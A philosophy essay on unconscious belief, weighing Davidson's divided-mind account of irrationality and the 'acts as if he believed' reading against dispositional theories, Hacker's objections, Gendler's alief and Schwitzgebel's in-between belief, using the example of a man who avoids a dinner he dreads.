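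Davidson offered an explanation in "First Person Authority" (1984) of why we presume that someone is right when she sincerely says what she believes, but not when she says what somebody else believes. He traces the difference to language. Suppose a woman says "The coffee is ready", and both she and her listener know that she holds this sentence true. The listener still has to work out what she means by it, and he could get this wrong. She does not have to work this out in the same way, because what her words mean depends largely on how she regularly uses them. Since she knows both that she holds the sentence true and what it means, she knows what she believes.

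This account suits unconscious belief fairly well. It gives people authority about the sentences they hold true, but the man in the office sincerely rejects "Today is Thursday". He therefore has no special authority about this belief, and nothing in the account prevents him from having it. Ludwig's *First-Person Knowledge and Authority* also allows for such cases. Something may block a standing mental state from appearing in consciousness, and then another person may be better placed than we are to say what we believe.

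However, a person's unconscious beliefs must be exceptions among a great many that he can state. An interpreter learns what a person's words mean partly by noticing which sentences he holds true and in what circumstances. If none of his sincere statements matched his beliefs, nobody could tell what he meant by them, and on Davidson's view it would be doubtful whether he had definite beliefs at all.

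Davidson's explanation also has a gap. *Triangulation, Interpretation, and First-Person Authority*, a dissertation on Davidson, concludes that he explains our authoritative knowledge of our beliefs, but not our authority about which attitude we have towards a given content. The man in the office understands "Today is Thursday", but he can't tell that he believes it rather than dreads it or merely entertains it. Davidson's explanation starts from a speaker who already knows which sentences she holds true, so it can't show that a person could believe something without this knowledge. His assumption that awareness is detachable is reasonable and fits the rest of his theory, but he has not proved it.

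An expressivist could reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. *Expression and the Unconscious* (2017) draws on Wittgenstein for an account in which first-person authority does not come from self-knowledge. If an avowal expresses a belief rather than reporting what a man finds by looking inward, he might have the belief but have lost the ability to express it by avowing it.

Davidson stipulates that unconscious states exist, and he needs them to be causes, so his view differs from the as-if reading. If we say only that something in the man makes him act as if he believed that it is Thursday, we leave out the belief and the desire that are supposed to explain what he does that evening. But we posit them because they explain his conduct, so in each case we have to ask how good the explanation is.

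### Freud's evidence

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, who spent much of his career criticising psychoanalysis, thinks that Davidson gives Freud too much credit. In *Does Freudian Theory Resolve “The Paradoxes of Irrationality”?* (2012, first presented in 1998), he points out that the three doctrines are not distinctively Freudian. Plato divided the soul into three parts, and the eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff divided the mind into faculties. Grünbaum argues that a theory's central claims should distinguish it from its rivals, as the parallel postulate distinguishes Euclid's geometry from others, and that Davidson was therefore wrong to call these doctrines central to Freud.

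Davidson could drop the word "central" without weakening his defence much. He argued that the doctrines are coherent and necessary to any explanation of irrationality. If they are necessary, it is unsurprising that Plato held something similar. Grünbaum grants for the sake of argument that they are necessary, and thinks Davidson should have presented his theory independently of Freud's and just noted that Freud's implies it.

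Grünbaum's other complaint is more serious for Freud. A young man quoting Virgil forgot the Latin word *aliquis*, and Freud attributed the lapse to a repressed fear that his lover was pregnant. If the young man forgot the word for a reason, he must have had a belief connecting the lapse with what he wanted, such as the belief that forgetting would somehow keep her from being pregnant. Grünbaum finds no evidence of any such belief. He makes a similar point about dreams, citing the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who argued that wishes cause our dreams but that we don't dream for reasons.

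Davidson's theory can accommodate this, since it allows a fear to cause a lapse of memory without being a reason for it. But it can accommodate a false story of this kind just as easily. When we explain ordinary conduct by someone's wish for economic security or a good reputation, we usually have plenty of other evidence that he has the wish. We could ask the man in the office, for example, what he thinks of his host. According to Grünbaum, Freud had no such independent evidence when he attributed repressed homosexual desires to people with paranoia. Davidson does not answer this objection in his essay, and did not set out to.

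### Is going back for the branch reasonable at all?

The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear objects to Davidson's description of the branch case. If the man thought the branch was dangerous in the hedge, he had a reason to take it out, but that doesn't explain why he put it back on the path, where he had tripped over it. Freud describes a man suddenly seized with uneasiness and acting under a compulsion. Lear suspects that Davidson makes the act sound more reasonable than it was because he thinks of the unconscious as a second mind with sensible reasons of its own.

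This is a good criticism of the example. Davidson could replace it with another of his own, in which he stays up late arguing about politics with a friend, although he isn't enjoying it and knows that neither will change the other's mind. The action has an intelligible motive but still goes against his judgement. But if Lear is right, the cases that interested Freud may be less like this one than Davidson assumed.

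Cavell (1998), in *Beside One's Self*, raises a related doubt in a largely sympathetic discussion. Davidson's man weighs everything up and then ignores the result. Cavell suggests that anxiety may have kept him from ever reaching an all-things-considered judgement, in which case he had none to ignore.

Cavell contrasts repression, in which a person disowns thoughts that are already fully formed, with what the French psychologist Pierre Janet called dissociation. Janet's patient Irene, aged 23, had nursed her dying mother and had hardly slept for sixty nights. Afterwards she seemed not to remember the death, and said she agreed that her mother was dead only because people kept telling her so. But at the sight of an empty bed she would act out the death for hours, lifting a glass to the lips of an imaginary person and begging her to drink. Cavell thinks the dissociated material in such a case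 does not consist of fully formed thoughts. If she is right, it may be too definite to say that Irene unconsciously believes that her mother is dead. Davidson could accept this, because he claims only that his scheme fits many common cases, but he would have to admit that it does not cover some of what psychoanalysts explain.

### Does dividing the mind explain anything?

Davidson draws a boundary in the mind wherever thoughts stop being reasons for one another, so saying that a man's mind is divided may only repeat that he is inconsistent. Sebastian Gardner, who has questioned whether Davidson's subsystems explain irrationality, describes the line between two contradictory beliefs as one that "reflects the impossibility of both beliefs being true" (quoted by Grünbaum). A line that only reflects the conflict doesn't explain how the conflict is possible. Cavell asks whether the wish splits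 the mind or banishes the principle to a part that was already separate.

Davidson concedes that his picture leaves much unexplained, including how the division arose, and he calls the boundaries "conceptual aids" to describing irrationality coherently. A division can be informative if we specify which other beliefs belong on each side. For example, if the man's belief that it is Thursday belongs with his beliefs about parking, we would expect him to move his car. If we don't have such detail, Gardner's doubt seems right to me, and the division adds little to the fact that the man's beliefs are inconsistent.

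John Heil argued in "Minds Divided" (1989) that we can explain irrationality without dividing the mind. Suppose someone wants to insult a man called Wayne but judges that he had better not. He may insult Wayne anyway because the desire moves him more strongly than the weight he gave it in his judgement would suggest. Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, replies that this explains the insult but not the irrationality, which lies in the conflict with the principle of continence. One mind still has to contain both the principle and an intention that violates it.

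When an agent lacks the principle, Davidson accepts Heil's kind of explanation, that one desire was stronger than another. So he and Heil disagree about whether holding the principle creates something further to explain. In an ordinary lapse like the insult, it is hard to see why a strong desire could not overpower a principle as it overpowers a competing desire. Contradictory beliefs make a better case for dividing the mind. People normally give up a belief when the evidence for its opposite is stronger, but Carlos does not.

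### Johnston's tropisms

Johnston's *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind* (1988) rejects both the divided mind and the assumption that leads to it. Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013) quotes Johnston's complaint that Davidson's view, taken literally, makes the self-deceiver "a victim of something like multiple-personality". Van Leeuwen adds that for one part of the mind to deceive another, it would need to have that goal, be able to pass information to the other part, and know what the other part already knew. But this objection applies better to stronger theories than Davidson's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) calls his division "relatively modest", since it requires only a boundary between the conflicting attitudes.

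Johnston's positive proposal is harder for Davidson to answer. Johnston thinks that minds have tropisms, which are automatic responses like a plant's growing towards the light. When people are anxious that something may be true and want it to be false, they tend to come to believe that it is false. This process serves a purpose, because the belief relieves their anxiety, but neither they nor any part of them intends the deception or carries out the process for a reason.

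This challenges the dilemma about causes. An anxious desire has content, so it is not a blind force, and it can cause the comforting belief without being a reason for it. Davidson held that reasons provide the only clear pattern for explaining one mental state by another, but tropisms would be a second pattern, and they don't require a divided mind. One of Davidson's own examples supports Johnston. Davidson remembers a name by humming a tune, and he agrees that the mental cause here is not a reason for its effect and that nothing irrational has happened. We would hardly explain this by placing the tune and the name in separate parts of his mind.

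The appeal to tropisms has its own difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the selectivity problem. People often badly want something to be true without coming to believe it, so defenders of the appeal must explain why the tropism operates only sometimes. Philosophers who think self-deception is intentional can say that people form the intention only sometimes. The philosopher Alfred Mele instead argues that people need less evidence for a belief when being wrong about it would do them little harm.

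Even if tropisms explain self-deception, self-deceivers could still have the unwelcome belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johnston accepts that they do, and that it helps produce the anxiety. He and Davidson could therefore agree that the man in the office believes it is Thursday, and disagree only about how he also came to believe it is Wednesday.

Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, goes further and denies that self-deception typically involves two contradictory beliefs. On his account, a person can be biased in treating the evidence because he wants something to be true, without believing at any level that it is false. The man might avoid the calendar because he suspects that it is Thursday. Van Leeuwen reports that critics of this approach ask how self-deceivers know what to avoid if they don't believe the unwelcome truth. A suspicion could be enough to keep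 the man away from a calendar, but it is a less convincing explanation if he also turns down every invitation for Friday because he expects to be apologising to his host.

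## What "acting as if you believed" amounts to

In Mele's account, the man in the office may suspect that it is Thursday without believing it. The as-if reading doesn't require even a suspicion. On this reading, "he unconsciously believes that today is Thursday" means that something in him causes him to act as if he believed that today is Thursday. Almost every word of this definition can be read in a weaker or a stronger sense, although it sounds like the most cautious thing anyone could say about him.

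### Something in him

Davidson describes solubility similarly. To call a substance soluble is to say that "an unspecified something" in its make-up will make it dissolve under the right conditions. Cooks knew that salt was soluble long before any chemist could identify what in its make-up caused it to dissolve.

Explanations of this kind usually tell us something, though not much. Davidson remarks that if we know what sunburn is, we learn nothing from hearing that someone is sunburned because he was in the sun. But if we hear that a pill put someone to sleep because it is soporific, we learn that it didn't work just as a placebo. The as-if explanation of the man's evening is like the one about the pill, since it rules out that his boss ordered him to stay or that the late job just happened to come up on a Thursday.

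The words "in him" need not refer to a separate item in his head. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) imagines a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The University is the way these are organised, not one more building. Someone who listed everything the man tends to do and then asked where the belief was might be making the same mistake. Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, uses a bank balance as a comparison. The bank is disposed to honour your commitments up to a certain amount, to pay out notes from its machines, and so on indefinitely. How it keeps track is a "wires and pulleys" question for technicians, and you can know your balance without knowing the answer.

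The phrase "something in him" also suggests that the something, rather than the man, does the acting. *The Metaphysics of Responsible Believing* objects that philosophers now treat mental states as individuals that can move arms and legs, and so lose sight of believers. But the man himself volunteered for the late job, whatever in him explains why.

### Causes

The as-if reading could use at least two ideas of causation, which Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, takes from the philosopher Ned Hall. One is dependence, which means that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The other is production, in which the cause helps to bring the effect about, like a cog in a mechanism. If causation here means dependence, the as-if reading is only the claim that, without that something, the man would have gone home at his usual time.

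Curry argues that we have no good evidence that people think of beliefs as producing behaviour when they explain what others do. He prefers Ryle's idea that to attribute a belief is to fit an act into a pattern of living. For example, his niece freely confesses to her mother that she has done something wrong. This makes sense if she believes that her mother loves her unconditionally, since the confession fits a pattern in which she generally tells her mother what matters to her and feels safe with her. We can see this pattern without assuming anything about the underlying processes.

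If Curry is right, and "causes" in the as-if reading means "produces", then accepting the reading means assuming more about the man's inner workings than we do when we ordinarily attribute a belief. That is awkward, since the reading's main attraction was that it let us assume less. Its defenders would do better to use "causes" to mean dependence.

Curry points out that Davidson, too, thought beliefs were dispositions, which are not events, although he is usually associated with the opposite view, that beliefs themselves produce actions. When a belief explains an action, there must also have been an event, such as noticing or remembering something. In the man's case, the event might be hearing the telephone, and his belief would be a standing condition that explains why he let it ring. The "something" in the as-if reading could be the event, the condition or both.

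### To act

A reflex can look exactly like an action without being one. Similarly, when a puppet's arm goes up, the puppet doesn't raise it. Wittgenstein asked what we must add to an arm's going up to get someone's raising an arm. Davidson answers that we need add nothing to the event, because some risings of arms are raisings, as some trees are oaks. Whether a rising is a raising depends on further conditions, which for Davidson include the agent's reasons.

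The man in the office volunteers for the late job on purpose, and he could probably give a reason, such as that a colleague needed help. So his reasons may already explain why he stays late, without any mention of Thursday. But they don't explain why he feels helpful, leaves calls unanswered and neglects his calendar all on the one evening when doing so keeps him from dinner. The as-if reading has to explain that pattern as well as the separate acts.

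### As if he believed

The belief that today is Thursday does not by itself lead to any particular behaviour. If the man wanted to go to the dinner, the same belief would have him out of the office by six. Schwitzgebel recalls an example of this from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in twenty-five minutes, but he is disposed to go there only if he wants to pick her up and isn't too confused about the way. "As if he believed that today is Thursday" must therefore be short for something like "as someone would who believed this, wanted to miss the dinner and knew when it started". (Other pairs of beliefs and desires might fit the same evening.)

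Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, doubts that we can avoid the word "believed" by saying instead that he acts as if it *were* Thursday. When people walk or jump, we don't say that they are acting as if the laws of gravity were true, although everything they do conforms to those laws. Hacker thinks the phrase makes sense only if it means acting as if one took the supposed fact as a reason, which is acting as if one believed it.

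This objection is serious for anyone who defines belief in general as acting as if something were true. It is less serious for the as-if reading, which is meant to explain only unconscious belief and can use ordinary believers as its standard of comparison. But the as-if reading does need an account of what ordinary believers do.

### Dispositional theories

Some philosophers think an account of acting as if you believed something would already be an account of belief. Alexander Bain wrote in 1859 that belief "has no meaning except in reference to our actions". In the 1930s R. B. Braithwaite proposed that to believe something is to entertain it and be disposed to act as if it were true.

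Ryle made the approach famous with the example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She is ready to say so, to object when others deny it, and to draw conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other people. Ryle calls a disposition like this, which shows itself in many ways, "multi-track". He does not treat people as infallible about their own minds, and against those who do, he cites Freud's evidence that people act on impulses they "vigorously disavow". He could presumably allow that the man has enough of the disposition to count as believing that it is Thursday.

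*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a more compact formula from Robert Stalnaker (1984). Someone believes that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if P and all her other beliefs were true. Under a matching formula, she desires that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P the case if her beliefs were true. Neither formula mentions awareness. Each refers to the other attitude, so we can't apply either formula to a single act in isolation.

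The man wants to miss the dinner, and staying until nine will satisfy that desire only if today is Thursday. By the formula, then, his staying counts towards his believing that it is Thursday. But he also wants to give his colleague a true answer, and saying "Wednesday" will not do that if today is Thursday. He is disposed partly like someone who believes it is Thursday and partly like someone who believes it is Wednesday, and the formula does not specify how to weigh these dispositions.

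Ruth Barcan Marcus's 1990 account of belief is the closest to the as-if reading. She holds that a person believes something if and only if, given her desires, needs and circumstances, she is disposed to act as if it were so. If Marcus is right, the as-if reading is close to a definition of belief, and hardly an alternative to attributing one, provided that "acts as if" covers what the person would do in other circumstances as well as what she actually does.

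Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that theories like Stalnaker's and Marcus's don't require a believer to have any particular internal structure. They conclude that, on these theories, even a simple AI system trained by reward could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals. Anyone who thinks this counts too many systems as believers will want a theory on which belief involves more than a disposition to act.

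Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions that goes with a belief its "dispositional stereotype". It covers what the believer consciously feels and thinks as well as what she does. A person believes something if she matches the stereotype closely enough, and in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Schwitzgebel lists unconscious belief among the familiar patterns of partial match, in which a person acts in various ways that fit the stereotype but is not disposed to admit the thought to herself because she finds it unacceptable.

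On this account, it matters why a disposition fails to show itself. *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* (Tumulty 2011) distinguishes dispositions that are held back from those that are lost. If I believe that the plans for your surprise party are going well but don't say so because you can hear me, I still have the disposition to say it, so my silence is no evidence against the belief. But someone who took a vow of silence twenty years ago may have lost the disposition to say what he believes, in which case he no longer fully matches the stereotype. It is hard to tell which case the man in the office fits. His "Wednesday" counts for little if repression is holding back a readiness to say "Thursday", but it counts against the belief if no such readiness is left.

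Schwitzgebel thinks that once we know all of someone's dispositions, there is no further fact about what that person "really" believes. On his view, if we knew all the dispositions of a man who acts as if he believes it is Thursday, we would only have to decide whether it was more helpful to say that he believes it or that he only acts as if he did.

### Why the something is not like the something in salt

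Davidson calls beliefs, desires and intentions "causal dispositions". Cain's desire for Abel's death disposes him to bring it about, given suitable beliefs and an opportunity. His belief that a stone can be lethal, together with certain desires, will cause him to form an intention. Once chemists know what makes salt dissolve, they can explain the dissolving without using the word "soluble", but Davidson denies that science can treat belief the same way.

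His reason is that we identify beliefs largely by their logical relations to one another. Someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should also believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If we are sure she believes this, and she then says something that seems to mean that Tahiti is *west* of Honolulu, we have probably misunderstood her. If there were too many exceptions, we could no longer say which beliefs she had, or that she had any. Unlike a physicist studying quarks, an interpreter has to judge the other person by standards of what it is reasonable to believe, and has to find that she mostly meets them.

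The unspecified something in the man therefore differs from the one in salt. Even if a neurologist found the brain state that keeps him at work, we would still have to ask whether its effects fit together as the effects of a belief about Thursday should, and neurology has no standard for that. The as-if reading requires the same standards, even if nobody calls the unspecified something a belief. To say that the man acts as if he believed it was Thursday, we need an idea of what it would be reasonable for a believer with his desires to do.

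Tumulty reaches a similar conclusion about dispositional theories. Someone who vividly imagines something may share many dispositions with someone who believes it, so we need norms to tell the two attitudes apart, such as the norm that beliefs should answer to evidence. This norm has an odd result when applied to the man in the office. Whatever guides his behavior has the date right, but he can go on sincerely saying it is Wednesday only because he avoids calendars.

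### Hacker's objection

Hacker thinks that belief is neither a mental state nor a disposition, and he names Davidson among those who call it a state. He argues that mental states such as cheerfulness or anxiety are states of consciousness, which stop when we fall asleep, whereas beliefs persist. He adds that nobody asked about a friend's state of mind would answer that the friend is in a state of believing that the shops are shut.

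Hacker argues that human dispositions are traits like timidity or tactlessness, which show themselves regularly. We describe them by what a person tends to do or feel, whereas we describe a belief by what the person takes to be so. If I believe that a friend is arriving on the 12.53, I may feel disposed to meet him, but I can't have a *disposition* to meet him today at 12.53, because dispositions are general. Believing also differs logically from tending to act as if one believed, because "I believe that it is Thursday, but it isn't" is a kind of contradiction, while "I tend to act as if it were Thursday, but it isn't" only needs explaining.

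Much of this concerns how we ordinarily use the words, so it has little force against someone who openly uses them differently. Schwitzgebel says his account may not quite match our ordinary understanding. Hacker considers a weaker theory, that belief is a tendency or liability to act as if something were so. He objects that we may forget a bit of gossip before it affects anything we do, and that someone sworn to secrecy may give no sign of what he knows. Schwitzgebel can deal with these cases, since the gossip might have surprised us while we remembered it, and the oath excuses the silence.

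A deeper objection of Hacker's is that someone is liable to act as if it were Thursday *because* he believes it is, so the liability can't be the belief. Davidson's example of a sleeping pill suggests a partial answer. The pill's power to cause sleep explains why the person who took it fell asleep, though not why the pill has that power. Similarly, a liability to act in a certain way could explain a particular act. But explaining an act by someone's reasons also tells us what he saw in it, which a bare liability does not.

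Hacker adds that a believer acts because something is so, or because he takes it to be so, rather than *as if* it were so. The man in the office can't give "because it's Thursday" as his reason for staying late. On this point Hacker's account of belief gives the as-if reading some support, since "as if" marks a difference between the man and someone who stays late knowing what day it is.

If belief is not a disposition, it is hard to say what it is. Hacker doubts that it belongs to any illuminating category, and would rather study how people use the verb "believe". McGinn, in *What is Belief?*, agrees that belief is neither a feeling nor a disposition, but insists that it is a mental state of a kind we only partly understand. He thinks even a conscious belief involves something unspecified.

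### If any cause will do

Taken literally, the as-if reading wrongly counts many people as unconscious believers. Hacker notes that in Stalinist Russia it was rational to resolve always to act and speak as if Stalin were a benevolent leader. Their fear caused the people who did this to act as if they believed it, but they did not believe it, consciously or unconsciously. An actor who plays a believer every night is in a similar position.

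Requiring that the person not be pretending would not exclude foxes. They eat as if they believed that protein was nutritious, and they are not pretending, but Hacker thinks it absurd to credit them with this belief.

An internal cause of the behavior is not enough for belief either. Atheist Ethicist's blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes an objection from the philosopher Graham Oddie to Stalnaker's formula for desire. A demon plants a chip in Radioman's brain so that whenever he believes he can turn on a radio within reach, he turns it on. The formula seems to imply that he wants the radios on. A similar chip could make the man in the office avoid calendars and telephones every Thursday and volunteer for late work at half past five. He would act as if he believed it was Thursday and wanted to miss a dinner, even if the chip contained only a timer.

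We might require the cause to be a mental state about the right thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a difficulty for this in its discussion of desire. A tennis player's belief that she is about to double-fault can make her double-fault. She serves as if she wanted to lose the point, and the cause is a mental state about double-faulting, but she has no such desire. Some theorists reply that a desire must also have the *function* of producing what is desired, which the player's belief does not. A defender of the as-if reading could likewise require the cause to have the function of guiding action in light of what day it is. The cause would then be much closer to a belief.

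### If the cause must do what a belief does

The man with the chip and the man in the office behave alike this evening, so we have to change the circumstances to tell them apart. Suppose a colleague mentions at lunch that the host has moved Thursday's dinner to Saturday. The man with the chip still volunteers at half past five. If the man in the office goes home on time, whatever controls his behavior responds to what he wants and what else he has learned.

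We could also give him a desire that has nothing to do with dinner. He might have a winning raffle ticket that expires at midnight on Thursday, and find himself cashing it that afternoon "to get it out of the way". Or he might glimpse a newspaper misprinted with Friday's date, which suggests that the dinner is over, and start answering his telephone again. Or he might turn down a two-day job because there is only one working day left before the weekend. In each case, he still sincerely says that it is Wednesday.

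Something in him would still cause him to act as if he believed that it was Thursday. But that something now combines with different desires, changes with the evidence and leads to further conclusions. Stalnaker and Marcus would call it a belief, and it is hard to see what someone who still insisted on "as if" would think it lacked.

The difference between believing and acting as if one believed can't just be that the man is unable to avow the belief. Unconscious believers are unable to do so by definition, so this can't show that he isn't one unless we have an independent argument that belief requires awareness. A defender of the as-if reading might instead appeal to Schwitzgebel's wider set of dispositions, noting that the man will feel surprise tomorrow and never says to himself that it is Thursday. This is consistent, and it gives "as if" a definite meaning. But it shifts the disagreement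 from what causes his behaviour to how much of a believer's conscious life someone must share in order to believe.

### Could the cause be something non-mental?

A defender might say that what makes the man act as if he believed is definitely non-mental, perhaps a quirk of his brain that isn't about anything. This runs into Davidson's dilemma, since a non-mental cause could explain what the man did that evening but not, on Davidson's view, why it was irrational.

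That may be too strong. A non-mental cause, such as a blow to the head, can make a person irrational as long as he has mental states that conflict, such as two contradictory beliefs. But the as-if reading, taken this way, removes one side of the conflict. Without the belief that it is Thursday, the man thinks it is Wednesday, lets a call go and helps a colleague. He may be careless about checking the date, but he isn't inconsistent.

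One can accept this and say that the man is not irrational but merely has a quirk. In some cases that will be right. But here the quirk keeps him from exactly the dinner he dislikes, so it would be a coincidence that his conduct matched his motive. Dread of the dinner would explain the match better, but dread is a mental state with content, so the cause would no longer be non-mental.

### Leaving the cause open

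The as-if theorist's best reply is to leave the cause unspecified. She has noticed a pattern in the man's behavior and thinks something in him is responsible, but she doesn't know what it is. People were right to call salt soluble when they knew nothing about its composition. The man's wife may be in the same position on Thursday evening, since she has seen the calendar and the unanswered call but has had no chance to test him with a raffle ticket. Her as-if description can be true even if the cause is unknown, and it is less likely to be false than any guess about his beliefs.

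This is a good defence of the description, but it leaves open whether the man has the belief. Davidson imagines counting sheep to get to sleep, and being so drowsy that he forgets the words "sheep" and "goat". He can still refer to each animal by its number. Animal number three is in fact a goat, but calling it "number three" neither states nor denies this. "Something in him" is similarly neutral about what that something is, so the as-if description is still true if what steers the man is a belief that today is Thursday.

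The neutral description, that something in a subject causes it to act as if it believed, also fits people whose beliefs nobody disputes. Something in Schwitzgebel's stingy host causes him to go to the fridge as if he believed there was beer in it, and that something is his belief that there is. So the description is compatible with attributing a belief. Anyone who uses it to deny that someone has a belief must add that the cause is not a belief, and then say which of a belief's usual effects are missing.

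The as-if reading was also supposed to give the whole meaning of "he unconsciously believes that today is Thursday". The neutral description is too weak for that, because it would also count Russians who acted like believers out of fear of Stalin as unconscious believers. The theorist can fairly reply that in casual talk about an absent-minded husband, the context excludes pretenders and brain chips. But his wife may also predict that he will move his car before the street cleaning. If she means "acts as if he believed it" to cover the car and whatever else might depend on its being Thursday, she is already treating whatever makes him act this way as a belief. If she means it to cover only what he does about the calendar, the telephone and the late job, she has given no reason to expect him to move the car.

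## Human cases that fall between belief and as-if behaviour

The man in the office is imaginary, so we can add details to his case. If he cashes a raffle ticket that expires on Thursday, the state guiding him combines with a desire unrelated to dinner. If a misprinted newspaper changes what he does, that state responds to evidence. If he turns down a two-day job because only one working day is left, it supports inference. A belief about the date should also persist across situations, such as on the train home when nobody is talking about dinner.

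Each of these four is a test for telling a belief from something that only produces similar behaviour. Real people usually pass some and fail others, and philosophers have proposed several states other than belief to explain the mixed results.

### Fear on a glass walkway

In 2007 a glass-floored walkway opened about 4,000 feet above the bottom of the Grand Canyon. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) quotes a newspaper report of a woman who held the side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other, and did not dare go near the middle. Visitors like her will readily say that the walkway is safe. Gendler thinks they must believe it, since nobody would step out over such a drop with even a slight doubt that the floor would hold.

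Gendler says that the woman believes the walkway is safe but has an "alief" that conflicts with this belief. A typical alief associates the look or thought of something with a feeling and a readiness to move in a certain way. Here, the look of a cliff edge is associated with fear and an impulse to retreat. The woman is not deceiving herself, because self-deceivers are reluctant to admit what they really believe. Nor has she forgotten that the glass is solid, or she would do more than hesitate.

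Some of Gendler's other cases involve little emotion. She once flew to a meeting without her wallet and had to borrow cash from a friend. While explaining that she needed the money because she had no wallet, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in.

In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues, participants watched an experimenter pour sugar from one container into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were noticeably reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from the bottle with the second label. Gendler points out that someone may know that "not poison" and "safe to consume" amount to the same thing and still react differently to the two phrases. This is very unlike belief, which ought to lead to the same conclusions however we word it.

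The philosopher H. H. Price described a case that looks similar but gives a different result on the persistence test. Some people step into a muddy or busy street to avoid walking under a ladder, although they deny believing that ladders bring bad luck. But if they are about to miss a train, they walk under the ladder without qualms. Price called this a half-belief, which people drop when circumstances change. Gendler doubts that anyone could drop the fear of the glass floor in this way. She thinks that if she had to cross a glass bridge to rescue her child, she would do it but still shudder. Closing her eyes would help more than being in a hurry, because the alief depends on what she sees.

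Crane and Farkas reply that we don't need a new kind of mental state to explain these cases. We already know that fear and disgust can survive the discovery that there is nothing to fear or be disgusted by. They seem right about the walkway. An ordinary habit, rather than fear, explains the search for the wallet.

Something in these people, whether we call it alief, fear or habit, makes them act in some respects as if they believed what they deny, and it is not a belief. On the as-if reading, the woman on the walkway would therefore count as unconsciously believing that it is unsafe. That seems wrong, because she chose to walk out on it and presumably would not stop her family from following her.

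### Imagination and phantasy

The philosopher David Velleman argued that imagining something can move us to act just as believing it does. He was arguing against what he called the purely motivational view of belief, and Stalnaker's formula is one version of that view. Velleman's main counterexample is a child who pretends to be an elephant. The child imagines that he is an elephant and acts like one, but he doesn't believe that he is one.

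Psychoanalysts use "phantasy" for imagining that may be unconscious. If Velleman is right, a phantasy could make someone act as if he believed something he does not believe, even unconsciously. Perhaps the man in the office avoids the telephone because of an unconscious phantasy about his host, and has no unconscious belief about the date.

O'Brien is not convinced that the child's imagining motivates him the way a belief would. One alternative is that the child wants to behave like an elephant and has beliefs about how elephants behave, in which case an ordinary belief and desire move him. *Is Self-Deception Pretense?* objects that Velleman conflates a strong sense of "motivational role", in which his claim is implausible, with a weak one, in which it explains nothing. *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026) argues that every recent view on which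 imagination motivates action still faces the objection that beliefs mediate between the imagining and the action.

Even if imagination can motivate us without beliefs, it differs from belief in how it responds to evidence. As Gendler says, we give up a belief when we learn that it is false, but we can go on imagining something that we know is false. This makes phantasy a poor explanation of the man's behaviour if he behaves this way only on Thursdays. A phantasy that it is Thursday could occur on any day, so something else in him would have to keep track of the day.

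Gendler suspects that many of Velleman's examples really involve alief. Participants' hesitation over a bottle labelled as not containing cyanide supports her view, at least for reactions of that kind. If they imagined anything, it was presumably a bottle with no poison in it, as the label said, and imagining that is no reason to hesitate.

### Juliet, who believes in equality and reacts otherwise

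Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes Juliet, an invented white philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, is convinced that all races are equally intelligent, and argues for this sincerely. But on the first day of term the black students in her class never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a good comment than when a white student does. When she helps hire an office manager, it takes more evidence to convince her that a black applicant is capable. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

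Juliet's reactions are much more like a belief than the fear on the walkway is. They affect her grading, her hiring decisions and what she expects of a cashier, so they combine with many different aims and persist across many situations. Philosophers have given four incompatible answers to the question of what people like her believe:

- Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman take the side of her considered judgement, so she believes in equality and only her habits and associations conflict with it.
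- David Hunter takes the side of her conduct. She believes that black people are less intelligent, and she is alienated from this belief because she judges it to be false.
- Darrell Rowbottom's view is that she shifts from one belief to the other as her circumstances change.
- On Brie Gertler's view, she has both beliefs at once.

Schwitzgebel rejects all four views. He thinks Gendler and Zimmerman leave out most of Juliet's daily life, and Hunter leaves out what she would say and how she would reason. If her belief shifts with the situation, it is unclear what she believes while she mows the lawn, thinking of nothing related to race. And if she believes both things, we still have to ask in which respects she acts on each.

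His own answer is that Juliet is in between believing and not believing. He compares her to a computer that almost never crashes except after a print job. Whether we should call it stable depends on who is asking. It is stable enough for a child who wants to play games on a plane, but not for a friend with a dissertation to print. Likewise, if we want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, it is fair to say that she believes the races are equal, but we should tell a black student deciding whether to take her class that she doesn't.

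Crane and Farkas object that all these views assume the conflict is about belief. Perhaps Juliet prefers the company of white students, which would be unjust if it affected how she treated people but would not require any belief about intelligence. This preference could explain why she invites only white students to special meetings, but not why a good essay by a black student surprises her, since we are surprised when something goes against our expectations, not our tastes. Crane and Farkas allow that in another version of the case she might be in two minds about intelligence, and her surprise is a reason to think that Schwitzgebel has described that version.

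### Whether implicit attitudes respond to evidence

Psychologists call reactions like Juliet's implicit attitudes. Gendler denies that they are beliefs mainly because beliefs change in response to evidence, whereas aliefs change only as habits do. Schwitzgebel replies that the difference is much smaller. When he starts parking in a new place, he may walk there the same evening without having to think about it. He also suspects that many people with liberal values would be slow to change their considered judgements about race if the evidence went against them.

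He also cites a 2009 study by Ashby Plant and colleagues, who reported that implicit prejudice against black people fell sharply when people had seen a lot of Barack Obama's presidential campaign. They measured it with the Implicit Association Test, which estimates how strongly people associate two things from how quickly they sort words or pictures. But repeatedly seeing an impressive candidate might change someone's associations without giving her what she would regard as evidence, so the study does little to settle whether implicit prejudice responds to evidence.

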